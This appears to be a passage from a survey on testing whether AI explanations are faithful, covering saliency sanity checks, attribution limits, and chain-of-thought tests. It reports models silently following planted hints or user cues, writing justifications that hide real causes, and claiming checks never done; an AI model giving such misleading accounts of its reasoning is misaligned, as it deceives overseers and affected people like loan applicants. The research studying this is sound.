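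The last remedy is to train the model on the kinds of changes that the test will make to its input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes this in its definition of faithfulness, which also requires an attribution to predict the effects of a stated family of changes to within a stated margin of error. Masking, for example, is a fair test of a model trained on texts with masked tokens. The extra work falls to the developer during training, and a buyer cannot make a finished model suitable for such tests.

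### Scrambling the model

Another check alters the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, applied it to image classifiers, where attribution methods highlight pixels instead of words. They replaced a trained classifier's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and recomputed the saliency maps at each stage. A classifier with random parameters has lost what it learned, so a map that explained how the trained classifier recognised a bird should change.

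Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM barely changed no matter how much of the model the researchers scrambled, while maps from plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM did change. With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after several stages of scrambling, but the scores' signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, no longer matched the original. The researchers also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, with similar results. Some of the maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, so a map can look sensible just because it reproduces outlines in the picture.

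*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this. Its experiments used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed from those it produced for a random model, so it passed the sanity check. The result of the check evidently depends on the images as well as the method.

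Passing the check shows only that a method's scores depend on the model's parameters; the scores could still be misleading. The check is easy to run because scrambling parameters takes no training. The loan vendor could run it on its own heat-maps, but the lender would need access to the parameters.

### A limit on SHAP and integrated gradients

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that any method that is complete and linear, a large class that includes SHAP and integrated gradients, can fail however carefully the scores are computed. A method is complete if the scores of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a baseline, such as a blank input or the training data. A method is linear if, when the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's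 score depends only on its own function.

Suppose a model uses only income to score applicants for approval. It gives one applicant a score of 0.5 and the baseline, an income of zero, a score of 0.3. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the difference, 0.2. This holds whether the score is still rising at her income or peaked at a lower income and is now falling. She therefore cannot learn from the attribution whether earning slightly more would raise her score.

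The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two rival hypotheses about how the output varies as one feature moves within a small range around its present value. A rule that chooses between them using only the attribution satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where specificity is the rate at which the rule accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the rate at which it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Both rates are for the worst case among the possible models. Tossing a coin achieves equality, so no such rule is guaranteed to beat a coin.

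The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and that the baseline includes values outside the small range. It also assumes that the family of models is flexible enough to take almost any shape outside that range, as neural networks are. One can then keep the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed and change its behaviour further away to produce any attribution value.

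Despite the theorem, these methods are exact for linear models, and a plain gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The methods might also do better on trained models than in the worst case, although the experiments are discouraging. On five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients almost always did about as well as guessing. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues tested no language models. They expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word has only two if it is either present or absent, so it is less clear what the theorem implies for deletion.

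To test whether a feature matters, it also still works to change the feature and run the model again. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to test, for ten features, whether a 5 per cent change in a feature moves the output by more than 1 per cent. This test has over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

The theorem doesn't apply to leave-one-out, because that method isn't complete. But if two passages state the same fact, removing only one of them changes nothing, so both score zero. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit. Explanations that give each feature one score cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features. The paper also shows that scoring groups of features can avoid this limit.

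### Passages in retrieved documents

Many companies connect a language model to a search tool that retrieves passages for it to read before answering. Passages suit deletion tests better than words do, because a prompt with four passages instead of five is still an ordinary prompt. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) reports such a test, with a control for damage to the prompt. The models usually gave the exact answer on 63 of 64 questions with all the passages present, and on 9 with the relevant passage removed. A sham deletion, which left that passage in, preserved 57 of 59 answers, so damage to the prompt can't explain the drop. But the researchers chose questions on which the passage had mattered in earlier runs, so the figures don't show how often passages matter in general.

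*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares four recent methods on models of 8 and 32 billion parameters. ContextCite removes random sets of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results. AttriBoT is a fast approximation to leave-one-out. TracLLM combines similar scores with a search designed for long inputs, and TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with a search for similar examples. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3 32B. The first two columns are for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several places, and the last two are for multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

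| Method | Fall in log-probability score when the top passage goes | How well scores predict the effects of other deletions (1 is best) | Share of the context's benefit that the top three passages keep | Share lost when those three go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 26.5 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| AttriBoT | 27.0 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| TracLLM | 25.8 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| TokenShapley | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.24 |

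The last two columns also measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but in terms of correct answers instead of probabilities, and high values are good in both. TracLLM did best on the two combined in seven of nine settings, so the evidence is strongest that it finds the passages a correct answer needs. ContextCite was best at predicting the effects of other deletions. Neither AttriBoT nor ContextCite consistently had the larger fall. On HotpotQA, AttriBoT's figure was twice ContextCite's for Qwen3 8B but about half of it for Llama 3 8B. Trinh and colleagues warn that the probability measures favour methods built in the same way. AttriBoT estimates the effect of removing one passage, which is what the first column measures.

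When a model reasons in writing before it answers, a passage of the input may affect the answer only through an earlier reasoning step, so direct attribution may miss its influence. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through those steps. Its tests removed the highest-scoring inputs and measured how far the probability of the original output fell. The graphs beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11 per cent on average. The models had 8 billion parameters, and the tests, like others that remove parts of the input, gave them unnatural text.

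Deleting a passage may also change nothing if the model already learned its content in training, even if the model would have used the passage. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some of the source material and computed the attributions again. Scores fell for the three deletion-based methods that use the response's probability, and the rankings of passages before and after fine-tuning overlapped by only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. No method could identify which passages' content the model had learned; the best was right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. Sun likewise found that highlights that do well on faithfulness tests may be poor indicators of whether a model used its context.

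This matters for citations, which readers take as the source of an answer. In the date-swapping experiment, Abbas and colleagues found that between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of citable claims came from memory, depending on the model, and models above 1.5 billion parameters attached citations to nearly all of these. The usual check, whether the passage supports the claim, did no better than chance at finding them. Leave-one-out was only a little better. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a claim from memory as more suspicious than a claim from the passages, was between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, where 0.5 is guessing. Comparing the model's probabilities for the disputed word with and without the passages averaged 0.79, the best of the ten methods. Abbas and colleagues still judge it too inaccurate to act on, because it detects whether the model has memorised a fact, and a model can take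 a fact from the passages even when it has memorised it.

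## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

A tester can inspect the fixed calculation behind a heat-map, but nothing about how a model writes its reasons ensures that they match the causes of its answer. Many researchers rely on these reasons anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chains of thought. They estimated that 217 make claims that hold only if the reasoning accurately describes the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

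Suppose the loan model writes a few sentences about each applicant before it decides, and for the declined applicant it writes about her income. Researchers have two main ways to test whether such reasoning reflects the model's real reasons. They can change the question and check whether the reasoning mentions the change, or edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes.

### Planting a hint

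The best-known test plants a cause and looks for it in the text:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a cue that points to a different answer, such as a line reporting that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the cued answer.
4. Count how often the reasoning on those questions mentions the cue.

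If the tester turns off random sampling, the cue is the only difference between the two runs, so it must have caused the switch. The tester then knows one real cause of the answer. The score is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter on the next question too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it led a model to a wrong answer, the model justified that answer in detail.

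In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a larger version on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. They put an explicit answer in the prompt. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives rates below 20 per cent for the same study, which may be for particular kinds of hint instead of the average. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and metadata. Acknowledgement varied with the model's architecture, its training and the kind of hint, so no single rate describes reasoning models well.

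The newest results concern models that work as agents and read emails, notes and files through software tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, the model writes about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicates the user's political leaning. The cue either summarises the leaning or provides raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model can infer it. It appears in either the user's message or a tool's output. The researchers counted a case only if the model took no firm side without the cue.

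They also set a stricter standard for the reasoning. It had to record a decision to tailor the answer, because a model can mention a preference once and then quietly argue for it throughout. Their main measure is

unverbalised adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − verbalised commitment rate)

Unverbalised adoption is the share of all answers that follow a cue without the model recording the decision to do so in its reasoning. If half of the answers follow the cue, and the model records the decision for 40 per cent of those, unverbalised adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. Unverbalised adoption was higher for tool cues on every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Telling the models to attribute their information to its sources narrowed this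 gap on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded the decision to follow cues in the user's message less often.

This matters to lenders, since a loan model would probably get an applicant's postcode from a database rather than from a user's remark. But the evidence covers only open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't publish its reasoning models' full chains of thought, so outsiders can't run the test on them and must rely on what OpenAI reports in its system cards.

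Step 4 is the weak point in practice, because another language model usually does the counting. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, report that their grader agreed with their own labels 80 per cent of the time. By those labels, only 36 per cent of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found only 31 per cent of the chains that mentioned it. Gema and colleagues regraded all their transcripts with a second model, which gave a higher rate of verbalised commitment for every model tested, although the main comparisons held. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, left the hint test out of their comparison of methods because its results are sensitive to the choice of grader. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*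 (2026) also examines this sensitivity. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how often the grader is right.

### Editing the reasoning

A hint test can reveal that the reasoning left something out. It can't reveal whether the text that is there did any work. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the text in four ways:

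- Early answering: cut the reasoning off after a given sentence and ask for the answer immediately.
- Adding mistakes: have another model put an error into one sentence, then let the tested model continue from there.
- Paraphrasing: have another model reword the beginning, then let the tested model continue.
- Filler tokens: replace the whole text with rows of dots.

In one of their algebra problems, 30 per cent of a population own a television and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2 per cent. The researchers introduced an error by changing 24 to 20 in the written reasoning. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent instead. The written step evidently mattered, since the answer changed when the step was altered.

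For each task, Lanham and colleagues cut the text at different points, plotted how often the model kept its original answer, and measured the area above the curve. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean the answer depended more on the text. These are some of their results for a 175-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
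|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the answer to more than 60 per cent of the algebra questions but fewer than 10 per cent of the science questions. On the logic questions, the model's answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on most other tasks, but accuracy changed little, so reasoning can influence a model's answers without improving them.

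Of the other two edits, one replaced the reasoning with dots to test whether the model uses the extra tokens for computation that the words don't describe. This gave no gain in accuracy. The other paraphrased the reasoning to test whether the model hides information in its choice of words, and accuracy barely changed. Both results come from one 2023 model, and developers have since changed how they train models to reason.

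If an edit changes the answer, the answer depended on the text, but the text may still omit other causes, as the postcode example shows. If an edit leaves the answer unchanged, the reasoning may not have affected the answer, or the model may have corrected the inserted error without mentioning it. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step. Lanham and colleagues point out that reasoning written after a model has settled on its answer could still be a true account of how it reached that answer.

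The difficulty of the questions complicates these tests. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model more often changed its answer after reasoning than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, dependence on the written reasoning was lowest for larger models and easier sums. A model that can do a sum in one step does not need its written working, so a low score may reflect an easy question. Comparing two models on the same questions may therefore measure how hard the questions are for each model.

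Reading a model's reasoning cannot replace these tests. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning affected its final answer, then had other language models guess which steps mattered. Even the larger models guessed little better than chance. When the researchers gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, a cue, most of its chains of reasoning contained no step with a consequential effect on the answer.

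### Erasing a step from the model

When a tester deletes a sentence from a model's written reasoning, the model may still recall the information it contained. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore alter the model itself. They split its reasoning into sentences and, for each one, make a copy of the model and train the copy to give that sentence a lower probability. They train only on content words, such as nouns, verbs and numbers, because otherwise the copy tends to lose the ability to write reasoning. Then they ask each copy the original question without letting it reason in writing. If the answer changes for at least one copy, they count the whole chain of reasoning as faithful.

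This needs controls, since damaging a model could also change its answers. The first control is whether the erasure worked, measured as

efficacy = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

where p is the probability of the sentence, adjusted for length. Average efficacy ranged from 19 to 72 per cent across four models and four sets of questions. The researchers didn't aim for 100 per cent, because a sentence with no probability at all would probably mean a broken model. The copies gave unchanged answers to between 95 and 99.5 per cent of 20 other questions from the same dataset, and their scores on a general knowledge test hardly moved.

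Erasing a step changed the answer in 22 to 71 per cent of the chains, depending on the model and dataset. Inserting a mistake changed it in 16 to 65 per cent, and the erasure figure was higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons. Some of the changes after erasure may be side effects, since each erasure also changed about 4 per cent of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to other OpenBookQA questions. A chain has about five sentences and passes if erasing any one of them changes the answer, so random side effects alone could pass roughly 18 per cent of chains. The actual figure was 69 per cent. For Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, the same calculation gives about 20 per cent against an actual 31, which is much weaker evidence that the answers depended on the erased steps.

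A positive result, if it isn't a side effect, means that the model relies on the knowledge in that sentence even when it answers without writing out its reasoning. Tutek and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a negative result can also mean that the erasure failed or that the model reached the same answer another way. But the test covers only what the reasoning includes. If the loan model used both income and postcode but wrote only about income, erasing the sentence about income might reverse the decision, and the explanation would pass even though it omits the postcode.

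People's ratings of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the step's measured effect (a correlation of 0.15).

### Contradictions without a planted cue

Ordinary users rarely plant hints, so the tests above might exaggerate the problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning in answers to plain factual questions without hints. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the reverse. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, usually on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no in 126 of 200 runs, often on the grounds that "south of" has no meaning for places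 on different continents. Its explanations never mentioned that the order of the names had affected its answers.

The full test used 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. A pair counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to that type of question had to lean towards yes or no by at least 5 points. The model also had to do worse on the question where that lean pointed to the wrong answer.

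| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (before instruction training) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 64,000 tokens | 0.25% |
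| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking up to 1,024 tokens | 0.04% |

All of these models are now old. The lowest rates are also too low to interpret closely. One of the researchers checked a sample of the final pairs by hand and judged 2 per cent of them ambiguous. Nine of the sixteen rates in the table are lower than that. An earlier version of the study, which filtered out ambiguous questions less strictly, found rates from 3.2 to 19.6 per cent.

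A model with no prior lean towards yes or no might also contradict itself because the reversed wording leads it to recall different facts. That explanation fits about half of a typical model's unfaithful pairs, in which the cited facts changed but the style of argument didn't, but not the roughly 18 per cent in which the model cited the same facts and argued differently. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B from before it started reasoning. The classifier accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how far the model leaned towards yes on different types of question. The lean was therefore partly present before the reasoning began, though the researchers have not shown that it caused the answers.

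Arcuschin and colleagues found a related problem in university-level competition mathematics. Asked for which n an equation has solutions in positive integers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example for n = 2, which failed, and then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer was right, but the text contained no such examination. They tested models from three developers, and in each case shortcuts like this were less common in the thinking versions.

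### One explanation, two verdicts

The same reasoning can fail the hint test and pass the filler-token test. Suppose the loan model would approve an applicant, but declines her when a line added to her form says that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model writes that her income leaves little room for repayments and doesn't mention the manager, so its reasoning fails the hint test. A tester then keeps the manager's line but replaces the reasoning with three dots. If the model now approves her, the sentence about income made the difference between approval and refusal, so the reasoning passes the filler-token test.

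Both results are right. The manager's line led the model to write the sentence, and the sentence led the model to decline. The applicant has learned about the sentence but not about the manager's line.

This example is invented, but Zaman and Srivastava found the same pattern on a large scale. In every setting with three small models, at least 80 per cent of the chains failed the hint test. They then ran two other tests on the chains that had failed. In many settings, more than 20 per cent of these passed the filler-token test. The figure reached 60 per cent for one of the small models and 72 per cent in a follow-up with larger models. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the failed chains to which they could apply the unlearning test passed it.

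The unlearning test wouldn't apply to the loan example because it requires the model to give the same answer with and without written reasoning, and here the answers differ. A chain passes the filler-token test only when removing it changes the answer. The chains that pass one test are therefore largely separate from those that pass the other, which is one reason to report both.

Sun and colleagues studied the disagreement by training models to do better on one test and measuring them on the others. Among tests that edit the reasoning, training on one improved the score on another in only 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other. If the tests all measured the same property, the gains should have carried over more reliably. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that faithfulness measures can disagree enough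 to change which explanations a developer would select as examples for a prompt.

### What the tests measure

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling an explanation unfaithful just because it leaves out a hint. A few sentences can't describe everything in a large computation, so an omission may only reflect compression. To test this, they sampled 128 chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance at k = 16 was about 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints in metadata or visual marks, the chance hardly rose as k increased. The first model could evidently mention the professor but often didn't, which is some evidence for compression. However, an applicant receives only one explanation, and it may omit the real reason even if other samples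 would have included it.

Their second argument is that reasoning can pass on a hint's influence without naming the hint. They separate two effects on the probability p of the hinted answer, averaging each over many questions:

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

Here x is the original question, x_h is the question with the hint, and c and c_h are the reasoning the model writes for each. To find the indirect effect in the loan example, one would pair the reasoning the model wrote after reading the manager's line with a form that lacks the line, and see whether refusal becomes more likely. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

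This is good evidence that the stated reasoning influenced the answer, but poor evidence that it disclosed its own causes. A text that turns the manager's wish into an argument about income can help produce the decision and still mislead the applicant about what caused it. The two sides differ partly over definitions. Barez and colleagues count the disclosure of every critical cause as part of faithfulness, while Zaman and Srivastava treat it as a separate matter of completeness. An auditor checking whether a model uses postcodes needs that disclosure under either definition. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount dangerous.

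In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Parcalabescu and Frank make a more general objection. They argue that such tests only compare a model's outputs with one another. If so, the tests measure self-consistency, and a model could be consistent even if its internal process was quite different from its account. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, uses Shapley values to score how much each input token contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores on a scale from −1 to 1. In one set of results for chains of thought, the averages for eleven models ranged from −0.11 to 0.18, so the tokens' contributions to the answer had little relation to their contributions to the explanation. Parcalabescu and Frank present CC-SHAP as a better test of self-consistency, not of faithfulness, and it shares the weaknesses of SHAP.

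Tutek and colleagues accept the objection, which is why they alter parameters instead of text. Arcuschin and colleagues accept it in part, describing consistent behaviour as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. That seems the right way to use these tests. If a model applies one rule to a question and another to its reverse, at least one of its explanations is incomplete, but passing the test rules out only this kind of failure.

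In a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Von Arx and Deng argued that incomplete reasoning may still be worth reading (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite Unfaithfulness*). Gema and colleagues measured how much it helps by having GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and judge whether a model had tailored its answer to the user's preference. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing. Access to the reasoning raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the reasoning in every condition. Reasoning should be more informative on tasks that a model can't do without writing out the steps, as the algebra results suggest. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend using reasoning to discount bad answers, since a visible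 flaw can justify doing so, but not to certify good ones.

Mayne and colleagues (2026) point out that tests based on finding errors become less informative as models improve. On the reversed questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget already had only two unfaithful pairs out of 4,834, too few to compare with a better model's. The number was low partly because the model sometimes declined to answer. Early answering has the opposite bias, since a more capable model relies less on its written reasoning and so appears less faithful on the same questions. A model could therefore score better on one test and worse on the other as it becomes more capable, even if its explanations are no more or less truthful. Mayne and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't depend on finding mistakes, Normalized Simulatability Gain, which is based on how much an explanation helps an observer predict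 what the model will do.

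## Testing whether an explanation lets an observer predict the model

Anyone who knows why the loan model declined one applicant should be able to predict what it will do with a similar one. If the model wrote "income too low", a reader would expect it to approve the same applicant on twice the income, and to still decline her if only her postcode changed. A tester can check both predictions by running the model again. Tests of simulatability work this way, and they need neither a planted hint nor access to the model's internals.

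### Explanations that people like

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, ran the first such test of free-text explanations on varied new questions. In one of their examples, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, because Morocco is mostly Muslim and bacon is pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to give the same answer about pork belly, but it answers that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation is coherent and factually sound, yet it misleads readers about how GPT-4 answers related questions.

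For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. People judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, and the researchers dropped the questions for which it implied none. They then computed

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer / questions with an implied answer

A second measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between those questions. "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general, though it may be less precise.

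On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was between 77 and 84 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was not clearly more precise than an explanation written afterwards. To check the method, the researchers made models justify answers the models had rejected, and precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent.

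People also rated how plausible the explanations were, and their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388, so disagreement among them can't account for the result. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make those explanations more predictive.

High precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped the observer. If the loan model declines nine applicants in ten, an observer who always predicts a refusal will be right 90 per cent of the time without reading the explanation.

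### Measuring the gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation:

1. The reference model, whose explanations are under test, answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a counterfactual, which is another case from the same dataset that differs in at most two attributes.
3. A predictor model sees the original question, the reference model's answer and the counterfactual, and predicts how the reference model will answer the counterfactual. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it.
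4. The reference model answers the counterfactual, which settles whether each prediction was right.

The score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no change in accuracy, and a negative score means that predictors did better without the explanations.

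The researchers took 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six describe people, and the model has to predict heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, income, whether an employee will leave, or whether a bank customer will open a deposit. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The 18 reference models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the researchers averaged the results over five predictors.

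Explanations from every reference model made the predictors more accurate, with NSG ranging from 11.0 per cent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, an NSG of 34.7 per cent. NSG rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but not among the commercial ones, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 per cent and the smaller Sonnet scored 33.8 per cent.

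NSG varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8 per cent on diabetes but only 6.0 per cent on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4 per cent, meaning its explanations made the predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. For the ten models they list, the rate ranged from 5.8 per cent (Gemini 3 Flash) to 15.1 per cent (Qwen 3 0.6B). They call these explanations highly misleading, which may be too strong for some of them. Their definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so an explanation that was merely unhelpful can count.

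In one of their cases, the explanation is plainly misleading. A self-driving car with failed brakes will kill four men if it continues straight ahead and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle of "not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Under the stated principle, the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. A reader of either model's principle would not have expected gender to matter.

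Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, and no explanation could let an observer predict this variation. To measure the effect, the researchers sampled two models' answers repeatedly. A predictor that always knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8 per cent, while the model's explanations gave 35.6 per cent. Randomness therefore explains only part of the shortfall.

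### Choosing the counterfactuals

A test can only reveal the influence of attributes that differ between the paired cases. If the two loan applications in each pair have the same postcode, the explanation "income too low" may score very well even if postcode also influences the model's decisions.

Changing one attribute at a time can produce descriptions of impossible people. Mayne and colleagues show that an earlier method produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. They avoid this by drawing pairs from existing data, although the employee dataset is synthetic and they generated the driving dilemmas by program. But if low incomes and disfavoured postcodes nearly always occur together in a lender's records, few pairs drawn from those records will differ in only one of the two. An auditor who suspects the postcode therefore also needs some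 artificial pairs that differ only in postcode, even if they are unusual.

In a test with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the researchers let the counterfactual differ from the original input in more attributes, up to five. A counterfactual that differs a lot from the original may also test general knowledge instead of the explanation. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also has to know how much the model thinks a bill weighs.

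Chen's team wrote questions to suit each explanation, while Mayne's team used the same pairs for every model. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, also fit the tests to the explanation, but warn that an explanation making a few simple claims may get easier tests than one describing a broad policy. With a fixed set, a vague explanation is still tested on hard cases, but some of the cases may be irrelevant to its claims.

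### Choosing the observer

The five predictors in the NSG study differed considerably. The last column below shows the result of applying the formula to their overall accuracies. The figures for the last two predictors come from a smaller sample of predictions.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
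| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

The stronger predictors gained less from the explanations because they could already guess more from the original answer. None of the five predictors was among the best models available, and a better one might gain even less. Part of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many answers to change. Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8 per cent of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 20.4 per cent. The predictors agreed fairly well on how to rank the 18 models, so the ranking is probably more reliable than any one score.

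A language model also differs from a person as an observer. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's answers about what an explanation implied matched people's answers almost as often as people's answers matched one another on the yes-or-no questions, while GPT-3.5's matched much less often. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used both people and language models as observers. A high score from language models alone shows that the explanation contains useful information, but a person, such as a loan applicant, may not be able to extract it.

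### Knowledge from outside the explanation

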